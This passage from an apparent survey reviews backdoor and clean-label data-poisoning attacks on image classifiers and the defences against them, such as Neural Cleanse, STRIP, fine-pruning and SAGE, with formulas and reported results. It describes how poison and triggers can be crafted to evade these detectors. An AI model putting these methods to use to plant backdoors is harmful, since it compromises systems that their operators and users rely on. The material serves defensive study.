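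All these tests poisoned at least 10% of a class, and rarer poison should be harder to isolate. K-means splits the points to minimise their average squared distance from their group's centre. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean points in half reduces that average by about 0.64σ², while separating the poison reduces it by ε(1 − ε)Δ², as before. By this estimate, separating the poison becomes the better split only when it lies about 2.7 standard deviations from the centre of the clean points if 10% of the class is poisoned, or about 11 if 0.5% is.

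The two groups can also separate poorly when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports this for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues had removed single-pixel poison from that dataset.

Once the defender has found the poisoned images, repairing the model is faster than retraining it from scratch. Chen and colleagues restored the poisoned digits' original labels and continued training on those images alone. This took 14 passes, compared with 80 for training from scratch on the full dataset. The error on a mixture of clean and poisoned digits fell from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%.

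### Neurons that clean pictures leave idle

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) developed a defence for companies that outsource training and so cannot inspect the pictures the trainer added. Two of them had worked on BadNets, in which some neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a network, became active only when the trigger was present. They reasoned that a defender could remove the backdoor by deleting neurons that ordinary pictures don't activate.

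The defender needs the network's weights and a set of clean validation pictures. He runs the pictures through the network and records each neuron's average output in the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan a picture for local patterns). He then deletes these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures accuracy after each deletion.

The defender first removes neurons that neither clean pictures nor the trigger activates, which changes nothing. The next neurons to go are those that respond to the trigger but not to clean pictures. In the experiments, the attack success rate dropped sharply once 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Removing more starts to lower accuracy on clean pictures. The defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure the attack success rate. Pruning therefore continues until accuracy has fallen by a set amount,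 which was 4% in these tests.

After pruning, the defender fine-tunes the network on clean pictures to recover the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning without pruning often fails because clean pictures don't activate the backdoor's neurons, so training leaves their weights unchanged. But fine-tuning helps if the backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary recognition, an arrangement that Liu and colleagues showed could defeat pruning alone.

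They tested the defence against the sunglasses attack on face recognition, an attack on traffic signs, and one on a network that recognises spoken digits. The table gives the attack success rate under each defence.

| System | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

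The sign attack counted any wrong answer as a success, which makes the attacker's task easier. Even so, misreading 29% of signs that carry a trigger would be unacceptable in a car. The full defence lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in these tests, and slightly raised it for the sign network. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out an attacker finding weights whose backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

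### The smallest pattern that changes every picture

Fine-pruning doesn't establish whether a network has a backdoor, so a cautious company would have to apply it to every model it receives. *Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, looks for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Making a clean network label every part "sound" requires altering a large area of each picture, but a small dot is enough in the network that the dishonest supplier has poisoned. For each class, the method finds the smallest alteration that makes the network assign all pictures to that class, then checks whether one class needs a far smaller alteration than the others.

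An alteration consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colour of every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so the pattern replaces a pixel completely where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. For a suspected target class t, the program looks for

the m and Δ that minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| over the clean pictures x

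where f is the network and ℓ is the usual training loss, which is low when the network assigns the altered pictures to t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks, and the program adjusts it so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still end up in class t. The search works like training, except that it changes the mask and pattern while keeping the network's weights fixed.

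Once it has a mask for every class, the program finds the median mask size and each size's distance from it. The median of these distances is the MAD, or median absolute deviation. A class's anomaly score is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The method flags a class if its score exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

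Suppose the factory runs this search on its ten classes, and the masks for the nine defect classes come to 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 105 and 120 pixels, while the mask for "sound" comes to 15. The median is 82.5 and the MAD is 12.5. "Sound" scores 67.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5) = 3.6, so the method flags it. The class with 120 pixels also scores just over 2, but the method ignores unusually large masks. If the supplier had used a bigger dot, so that the mask for "sound" came to 50 pixels, the score would have been 1.75 and the method would have missed the backdoor.

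Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had a class with a score above 3, while the clean version of each network stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a face network with 1,283 people.

For the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, the reconstructed pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly similar. The other two networks had been backdoored with an attack whose trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons. Their reconstructed patterns were 9% and 16% of the size of the real triggers and appeared elsewhere in the image. A company could therefore detect such a backdoor without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

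The reconstructed pattern can also be used to repair the network. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data in most cases, pasted the pattern onto a fifth of those pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on them for a single pass. The attack success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. When they trained on clean pictures alone, the rate stayed above 93% in the four BadNets-style networks. Fine-tuning alone had also worked poorly on Liu and colleagues' traffic signs. When Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on their own network for German traffic signs, its accuracy dropped rapidly.

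The search takes time because the program repeats it for every class. The full search on the face network with 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most of the searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the method's limits:

- **Large triggers.** On the traffic signs, a square wider than 14 of the picture's 32 pixels needed a mask as large as those of the clean classes, so its score fell below 2.
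- **Many target classes.** When more than eight of the 43 sign classes had their own trigger, small masks were no longer unusual enough to stand out.
- **Several triggers for one class.** The search finds one trigger at a time. With nine triggers, three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of each below 5%.
- **Triggers that work only on some classes.** A pattern that turns cracked parts into sound ones but does nothing to dented parts doesn't send all pictures to "sound". The defender must then search every pair of original and target class, which means 90 searches at the factory instead of ten. This worked in a test on digits.

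### Overlaying other pictures

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed checking each picture as it reaches a network already in use. The method needs no access to the network's weights. It relies on the fact that an ordinary backdoor's trigger works on any picture, and so should still work when another picture is laid over it.

When a photograph arrives, the program makes N copies and blends each with a different clean picture. At the factory, one copy might be overlaid with a dented part and another with a scratched one. Without a dot, the blends should confuse the network. With a dot, it should answer "sound" confidently every time. The program measures this with entropy:

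H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ, where Hₙ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the network's probability for class i on the nth blend. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally between two classes has an entropy of 1. The program rejects a picture if the average entropy H across its blends falls below a threshold.

The formula measures how uncertain each prediction is, although Gao and colleagues describe the method as detecting predictions that hardly vary from one blend to the next. A network that gave ten different answers, each with complete confidence, would also score 0. The method therefore depends on blending to make the network uncertain about clean pictures as well as to change its answers.

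The defender can set the threshold without knowing the trigger. They calculate H for a set of clean images, assume the values follow a normal distribution, and choose the threshold below which 1% of them should fall. In one CIFAR-10 test, H had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives a threshold of about 0.27.

The researchers tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each experiment, with 100 overlays per picture. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean pictures, STRIP caught every triggered picture on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger, it missed 1.85%. The researchers write that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses below 1%, but their own table contradicts this. STRIP also caught every picture with a faint cartoon cat across the whole image, a type of large trigger that is difficult for Neural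 Cleanse.

Ten overlays were enough on the traffic signs, and they added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that otherwise took 4.6. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the extra computing time. If the factory inspects 10,000 parts a day and five have the dot, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms a day, in addition to the five correct alarms.

Like Neural Cleanse, STRIP has difficulty with triggers that work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues built one for CIFAR-10 that made the network classify pictures from seven classes as "horse" 98% of the time, but ships only 20% and trucks only 12%. Overlaying a ship or a truck can therefore stop the trigger from working, so the picture resembles a clean one. The researchers concluded that STRIP is not effective against such backdoors. The supplier could create one at the factory just by adding some dotted pictures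 of dented and scratched parts with their correct labels, which would teach the network to ignore the dot on them.

### Access and assumptions

The table lists what each defence requires and which poisons violate its assumption. Gao and colleagues class Neural Cleanse as a black-box method because it does not inspect individual neurons, but its search normally needs the model's weights to calculate how to change the mask and pattern. The original results came mostly from small images with visible triggers, and *SoK* found that several defences performed much worse in later tests on harder data and stealthier attacks.

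| Method | Suspect training data | Weights or queries | Clean images | Poison that violates its assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | All of it | Features from a network the defender trains | None | Images whose features overlap with those of the target class |
| Activation clustering | All of it | Features from a network the defender trains | None | Images with overlapping features, or too few to form their own group |
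| Fine-pruning | None | Weights, which the defender must be able to change | For measuring neurons and fine-tuning | A backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary recognition and survives fine-tuning |
| Neural Cleanse | None | Weights, for the search | For the search | Large triggers, many target classes, or triggers that work only on some classes |
| STRIP | None | Queries that return class probabilities | For overlays and setting the threshold | Triggers that work only on some classes |

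## Poisoned images with correct labels, 2018–2026

Most of the poisoned images in those detector tests had wrong labels, and a company can find wrong labels without looking for a backdoor. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry hid 100 mislabelled images containing a trigger among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss of every image in the training set. The 300 images with the highest loss, few enough to inspect by hand, included about 20 of the 100 mislabelled ones.

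Checking for wrong labels doesn't detect poisoned images that are correctly labelled. The attacker also needs less access, because he can supply the images and let honest annotators label them.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed a targeted attack on companies that fine-tune a pre-trained encoder. The attacker knows the encoder and its parameters but not the company's training data. He wants the network to misclassify one photograph, the target image t. He also picks an ordinary base image b from the class that he wants the network to output instead. At the factory, t could be the photograph of one particular cracked casing and b a photograph of a sound part. He then searches for a poisoned picture:

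p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the encoder computes for x. The first term is small when the poisoned picture has nearly the same features as the picture of the cracked casing. The second is small when its pixels nearly match those of the base image, which shows a sound part, so an inspector labels it "sound" in good faith. A larger β keeps the poisoned picture closer to the base image.

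The search starts from b and alternates between two steps. One changes the pixels to move the features towards those of t, and the other moves the pixels part of the way back towards b. The search can succeed because small pixel changes can greatly change the features, a weakness that evasion attacks also exploit.

When the company trains the last layer, it has to learn to label the poisoned picture "sound" even though the picture's features lie among those of cracked parts. This shifts the boundary between the classes so that the poisoned picture falls on the "sound" side, along with the casing whose features are close to the picture's.

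Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They trained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, with 900 pictures of each. In each of 1,099 experiments, they used a single poisoned picture and a different test photograph as the target. The network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the other test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

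The attack's 100% success rate depended partly on the small training set. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that such a rate isn't possible in general. With the same encoder and ten classes, the factory's last layer would have 20,480 weights for 100,000 pictures. It might then misclassify a single poisoned picture, and the attack would fail.

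### Retraining the whole network

A single poisoned picture failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a small network. The network had already learned CIFAR-10, and they trained it for ten more passes over the data. To make it label a photograph of an airplane "frog", they gave it a picture of a frog with the airplane's features. Training hardly moved the boundary in the last layer, but it changed the early layers until the poisoned frog had a frog's features again, while the airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes.

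To prevent this separation, the researchers blended the target airplane into each base image at 30% strength, much as Chen, Liu and colleagues had blended a cartoon cat into faces. Each poisoned frog then contained some of the airplane, which made the two harder for the network to separate. The researchers also used many poisoned images, each made from a different frog. The network could then classify the airplane correctly only by learning features that separated it from all of them, and often it grouped the airplane with the frogs instead.

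With 50 poisoned pictures, or 0.1% of the training set, about 60% of attacks made the network label a chosen bird "dog". For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with randomly chosen targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Removing the feature search, the blending or the variety of base images made the attack unreliable. *MetaPoison* (2020) also calls the blending critical to this result. The network was weak, with 74.5% accuracy on clean test pictures. Shafahi and colleagues expected inspectors to miss the faint target in these tiny images unless they knew what to look for or saw all the poisoned pictures side by side.

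The attacker also has to know which encoder the company uses. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two pictures with similar features in one network may have quite different features in another. In *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues therefore crafted a group of poisoned images on several substitute networks at once, so that the target lay near the centre of the group in each network's features. An earlier method had surrounded the target but often left it near the edge of the group. Centring the target raised the success rate on networks the attacker had not seen.

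An attacker can't count on a factory photographing a casing from the angle he expected. Aghakhani and colleagues crafted poison from several photographs of an object, and in tests where the victim trained only the model's last layer, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of new photographs of that object.

### Gradient matching

Feature collision targets features that an encoder has learned before the company starts training. A company that trains from scratch begins with random parameters, so the attacker has no such encoder to target. *MetaPoison* presented the first clean-label attack to succeed in this setting on CIFAR-10. Each time the attack adjusts the poisoned pictures, it simulates a few of the victim's training steps on 24 networks at different stages of training. This takes as much computing as 8,893 ordinary passes over the training data, according to *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and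 colleagues, 2020), which presented a method that needs much less computing.

If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, the network would learn that label. He can't, because the labels have to be right. But a picture affects training only through its gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss on that picture rises as the parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Correctly labelled pictures can therefore have the same effect as the mislabelled target if their combined gradient points the same way. The attacker changes their pixels to minimise

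1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t is the gradient for the target image with the attacker's label, and g_p is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned pictures with their own, correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a network has only two parameters. The gradient of the loss on the target image, with the attacker's label, is g_t = (3, 4), and the gradient of the loss on the poisoned images is g_p = (4, 3). The cosine similarity between them is 24/25, or 0.96. A training step on the poisoned images with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the parameters by −0.04 and −0.03. This also lowers the loss on the target by about 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.24, so the network moves towards the attacker's label for the target image, even though that image is not in the training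 set.

The attacker computes these gradients on a clean network he already has. He takes pictures from the class he wants the network to output and changes each colour value by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 255. The gradients of the victim's network will differ from his and keep changing during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that training on the poison keeps lowering the loss on the mislabelled target if the gradients stay aligned throughout and the steps are small enough. They could not guarantee the alignment, but when they measured it in one poisoned network, it stayed positive on average throughout training.

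Many companies randomly crop and flip their training images to add variety. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poison, the rate rose back to 91.25%.

The method was also fast enough to use on ImageNet. Crafting the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and ε = 8, the attack succeeded for eight of ten target images against ResNet-18, a standard network, which was trained from scratch once for each target.

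The poison rate of 0.05% amounts to about half of an average class, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and all the poisoned pictures for one target come from a single class. To make a network mistake an otter for a Labrador, the attacker would have to alter about half of the Labrador pictures.

Geiping and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the network's design. They poisoned 0.1% of the images, about as many as a whole class contains, and allowed larger changes to them (ε = 32). The attack aimed to make the classifier label a photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever". Over five training runs, this label was the classifier's top prediction once and among its top five every time. The test shows that the poison can affect a network of unknown design, but it used only one target,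 and a system that acts on the top prediction would have made the intended mistake in only one run.

Removing outliers hardly helped. In a test on CIFAR-10 where 40% of the pictures in one class were poisoned, a filter that deleted the 500 most unusual pictures in that class caught 248 of the poisoned ones, while deleting 500 at random would have caught about 200. Adding noise to the gradients during training, a privacy technique that limits each picture's influence, worked better. But reducing the attack success rate below 15% this way also reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

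### Clean-label backdoors

Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images and changing nothing else rarely plants a backdoor. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* reports that poisoning a quarter of the target class with the BadNets trigger gave an attack success rate above 50% for only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

The paper's solution is to make the ordinary features of the poisoned pictures harder to learn from, so that the network is more likely to rely on the trigger. One method uses an image-generating network to shift a picture slightly towards another class. The more effective method uses a technique from evasion attacks. The attacker changes the picture, within a fixed limit, to increase his own classifier's loss as much as possible. To a person the picture still shows a bird, but its features now point partly to other classes. He then adds the trigger and leaves the label as "bird".

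With the small changes that kept the labels believable, 75 poisoned pictures (1.5% of the target class, or 0.15% of the training set) gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The network's loss on the poisoned pictures with the trigger removed stayed high throughout training, which shows that the network was relying on the trigger. When the researchers poisoned every picture in a class, the network misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was absent.

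These first tests used an obvious black-and-white pattern in one corner and no random cropping. Adding cropping and flipping made the trigger almost useless, so the researchers had to repeat it in all four corners. They also made it fainter, and this version needed about 300 pictures, or 6% of the class. As with the blended glasses of 2017, the attacker can use the trigger at full strength on the trained network. Doing so raised the success rate to nearly 100% for every class where the faint trigger had reached 20%.

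The attacker also needs a classifier that recognises the other classes, and therefore pictures of them. Somebody who contributes photographs of his own face to a shared dataset may have no idea who else is in it. For this kind of attacker, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, devised a method that needs only examples of the target class and some public images of a similar kind. Instead of choosing a pattern and forcing the network to learn it, the attacker computes a trigger that suits the class:

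δ* = the δ that minimises the sum of ℓ(f_s(x + δ), t) over pictures x of the target class t

Here ℓ is the loss and f_s is a substitute network, which the attacker trains on the public images and then briefly on the target class. The pattern δ* is faint and exaggerates the features that the substitute network uses to recognise the target class, which at the factory would be sound parts. The attacker adds δ* to a few pictures of that class, changing no colour value by more than 16 out of 255, and later triggers the backdoor with the same pattern at three times the strength.

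Zeng and colleagues compared this with earlier attacks using the same number of poisoned pictures. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, on photographs of 83 public figures, and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The shares of the target class are based on classes of average size.

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Share of whole set | Share of target class | Narcissus | Label-consistent attack | BadNets with wrong labels |
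|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.1% |
| Faces | 3 | 0.024% | 2% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 85.8% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. The label-consistent attack looks worse here than in its own paper because its faint version needed around 300 pictures on CIFAR-10 but had only 25 here. Even so, Narcissus beat BadNets on all three datasets without changing any labels.

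Zeng and colleagues report that neither Neural Cleanse nor fine-pruning reliably stopped the attack. They argue that this is because the trigger is so similar to the class's real features that removing it damages accuracy first. A detector that looks for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels found the poisoned pictures, but it failed once the researchers restricted the trigger to smooth patterns.

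### Filtering by nearest neighbours

In a feature-collision attack, the poisoned picture has the label "sound", but the pictures with the most similar features are mostly of cracked parts. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses this mismatch to filter the training data. For every training picture, the defender finds the k pictures closest to it in feature space and deletes the picture if its label differs from their most common label. The defender needs no verified examples, but has to trust that most labels are right, as they are in a clean-label attack.

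Suppose the factory sets k to 50. The filter deletes a poisoned picture if 45 of its neighbours are labelled "cracked" and five are labelled "sound". An attacker can defeat this setting by placing 60 poisoned pictures around the casing, because each one's 50 nearest neighbours may all be poisoned too. Raising k to 200 would include enough pictures of cracked parts to outvote them, but it would also put more clean pictures at risk of deletion.

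Aghakhani and colleagues found that to stop their attack completely, the filter had to delete 5% of the training set. Only 1% was poisoned, so four out of five deleted pictures were clean. They add that no value of k helps if the poisoned pictures outnumber the clean ones in the target image's true class. The filter also has trouble when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because its neighbours have no common label that could outvote the poison.

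Geiping and colleagues found that the poisoned images made by gradient matching were spread through feature space much like clean ones, rather than placed next to the target. This leaves few mismatched neighbours for the filter to find.

### Comparing images with known poison

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has already identified a few poisoned images. Other defences that use verified images typically need 100 to 10,000 clean ones. SAGE needed 22 images on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones from the class the attacker used.

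So few examples are not enough to train a detector. The researchers instead trained an encoder on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 other classes, so that images of the same class had similar features. The encoder then stays fixed, and SAGE uses it to compare each unverified training image i with every verified image j:

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ · s_ij) g_j / Σⱼ exp(τ · s_ij)

Here s_ij, which is at most 1, is the similarity between the features of the two images, and g_j is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score is a weighted vote of the verified images. τ, which the program sets while training the encoder, determines how much more the most similar ones count. SAGE deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

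For example, suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to the two verified poisons, 0.6 to the two clean images of its class and 0.1 to the other 18. Its score is 0.95, so SAGE deletes it. A clean image of the same class, with a similarity of 0.7 to the two clean images and 0.6 to the poisons, scores 0.26, so SAGE keeps it.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, each at three strengths and with 500 poisoned images. They ran each combination 20 times. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every combination while deleting less than 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean. At most one attack in 20 still succeeded. EPIC, a defence that drops isolated images during training, let as few attacks succeed as SAGE did in one of the gradient-matching tests,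 but it deleted about 20,000 images, compared with SAGE's 900.

Some of the headline figures are weaker evidence for SAGE than they appear. Feature collision succeeded in only 15% to 35% of runs without any defence, so SAGE had less to prevent. Under gradient matching, clean accuracy fell from about 95% without a defence to 90% after SAGE, but it fell just as far when deep k-NN filtering deleted only about 205 of the 50,000 images. Losing 0.4% of the data shouldn't lower accuracy by five percentage points, so the defended and undefended networks probably differed in some other way. That difference may also explain part of the drop in attack success. In the same test, deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%.

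SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which uses an existing trigger and selects the target-class images in which it will work best. Each attack poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the dataset. The table shows the attack success rate without a defence, after SAGE and after activation clustering.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering |
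|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 90% | 27% | 89% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended trigger | 94% | 46% | 94% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave-pattern trigger | 94% | 34% | 94% |

Activation clustering and two newer methods stopped Narcissus better than SAGE did, but with clean accuracy of 90–91%, against SAGE's 93%. They did much worse than SAGE against all three versions of Wicked Oddities. Another recent defence, FLARE, cut the success rate of every attack to about 10% or less, but its networks classified only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly. SAGE kept accuracy at 93% or more, but left backdoors that worked on a quarter to nearly half of the images with the trigger, which would still be useful to an attacker.

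It also did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where it found an average of 126 of 250 poisoned images. Bullseye Polytope's successes fell from six runs in 20 to two.

The defender must also find the first two poisoned images. At a poison rate of 1%, an expert who recognised every poisoned image would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. The number would be much higher if the expert missed over 86% of the poisoned images, as human inspectors did in a study that Han and colleagues cite. Han and colleagues assume that the verified labels are correct and did not test what happens when a poisoned image gets into the clean group.

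Han and colleagues also did not test SAGE against an adaptive attacker. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to each other, so that two known examples would reveal little about the rest, though each image might then do less damage. It is also unclear how well SAGE would work at the factory, because an encoder trained on everyday photographs may not separate poisoned pictures of metal parts from clean ones. Han and colleagues warn that performance may decline on images unlike natural photographs, such as medical scans.

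## Invisible triggers and everyday objects as triggers, 2019–2026

The first detectors worked best when the trigger was a small, fixed pattern pasted onto the picture. Researchers then built other triggers. Some are pixel changes that people hardly notice, which an attacker needs software to add. Others are real objects that the attacker can wear or stick onto something in front of the camera. Success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the other.

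### Reflections and warps

Refool, published in 2020 as *Reflection Backdoor*, adds a reflection to the image, like one in a photograph taken through a window. The poisoned images keep their correct labels. Abbasi and colleagues call this a natural trigger because reflections occur in ordinary photographs, so a person who notices one has an innocent explanation for it. Neural Cleanse may miss the trigger because it looks for an unusually small mask, and a reflection can cover much of the image. STRIP may still work, since it detected a trigger consisting of a faint cartoon cat spread over the whole image.

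Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, add nothing to the picture and bend it slightly instead:

1. Lay a grid of 4 × 4 points over the picture and draw a random shift for each point.
2. Scale the shifts to a small average size.
3. Interpolate between the points to get a smooth field of shifts, one for every pixel.
4. Give each pixel the colour found at its shifted position in the original.

For example, if the shift is half a pixel to the right, the new colour is the average of the old pixel and its right-hand neighbour. The attacker generates the field once and uses it for every picture.

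Networks trained only on clean and warped pictures learned traces that the warp left in individual pixels rather than the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse could imitate these traces with a few scattered points. Nguyen and Tran therefore gave 10% of the training pictures the attacker's warp and label, and another 20% a different warp with the correct label, so that the network had to tell the attacker's warp from others. The attack succeeded 98.8% to 99.9% of the time on digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and faces. The attacker in these tests controls the whole training process, as in outsourced training.

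Neural Cleanse then found nothing unusual, because it searches for triggers that replace pixels with fixed colours, and the effect of a warp depends on the picture underneath. STRIP also failed, because overlaying another picture destroys the warp. Spectral signatures could not separate 1,172 warped images from 5,000 clean ones.

People did somewhat better than these programs. Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 25 original traffic signs from 25 altered copies. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for originals, compared with 2.3% of the signs with Refool's reflections. They caught the other warped signs, sometimes because a round sign was not quite round. An annotator who had never heard of the attack would probably catch fewer.

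The warp also worked when the researchers displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network gave the attacker's answer for 96% of them. But the researchers had applied the warp with software before taking the photographs. An attacker might hold a warped picture up to a camera on a screen or in print, but the factory's dishonest supplier cannot bend a metal part by a fraction of a pixel.

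### A different trigger for each picture

In 2020, Nguyen and Tran published an input-aware attack, in which a second network, called a generator, produces a trigger for each picture. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the trigger cannot be reused on other pictures, so there is no single pattern that works on every picture for Neural Cleanse to find. An overlay should also disrupt the backdoor, because it changes the picture for which the generator made the trigger. Feng, Su and colleagues note in *Lilith* (2026) that the attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, which requires control of training.

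A sample-specific attack from 2021 requires only control of the data. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network hides a string of text chosen by the attacker inside each picture. The pixel changes that carry the string differ from picture to picture, so this attack also has no single pattern to reconstruct.

*PASTA* presents an attack in which the attacker trains the model and can then place the trigger anywhere in the picture. It targets vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into square patches and compare every patch with the others. A trigger learned in one patch also works in neighbouring patches, and training with the trigger in several positions extends this effect. The average success rate over all positions was 99.13%.

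Neural Cleanse also has trouble when many classes have a backdoor. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, made a faint trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They report success rates of up to 91.3% and poison rates as low as 0.16%, or about two images per class. So few can be enough because the method designs the triggers of similar classes together, and teaching the network one helps it learn the others.

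### Objects in front of the camera

Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack of 2017 had mixed results when five people wore real glasses. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They used a phone to take 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. They then fine-tuned three pre-trained face recognition networks to identify the ten people. The attacker could add mislabelled photographs to the training data but could not control training.

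The table gives the attack success rate when 25% of the training pictures were poisoned, averaged over all ten choices of target person.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
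| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

White tape did not exceed a 90% attack success rate on DenseNet, although Wenger and colleagues write that every object except the earrings did. They also describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true of the sunglasses, but accuracy fell from 99–100% to about 90% with the dots on two networks, and to 63% with the earrings on DenseNet. A company that knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed these drops.

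The earrings failed because people wear them away from the facial features these networks use for identification. The tattoos were about as small but worked well because they were on the face. When the researchers used editing software to move an earring away from the centre of the face, the attack weakened. In a comparison on VGG16, moving the trigger off the face cut the success rate from 99% to 69% for earrings, from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for sunglasses.

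A poison rate of 25% is very high, although in such a small dataset it is only about 140 photographs. To test a weaker attacker, the researchers added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures and poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' pictures, with a public figure as the target. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

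The attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the object. Networks trained on faces with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to photographs of people wearing real ones at about the same rate as to edited pictures. Chen and colleagues had needed some real photographs among their poisoned images, possibly because they used far fewer poisoned images in a much larger dataset.

The test closest to the factory's situation used nine classes of everyday objects, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time once 10% of the training data was poisoned. Wenger and colleagues call this initial evidence.

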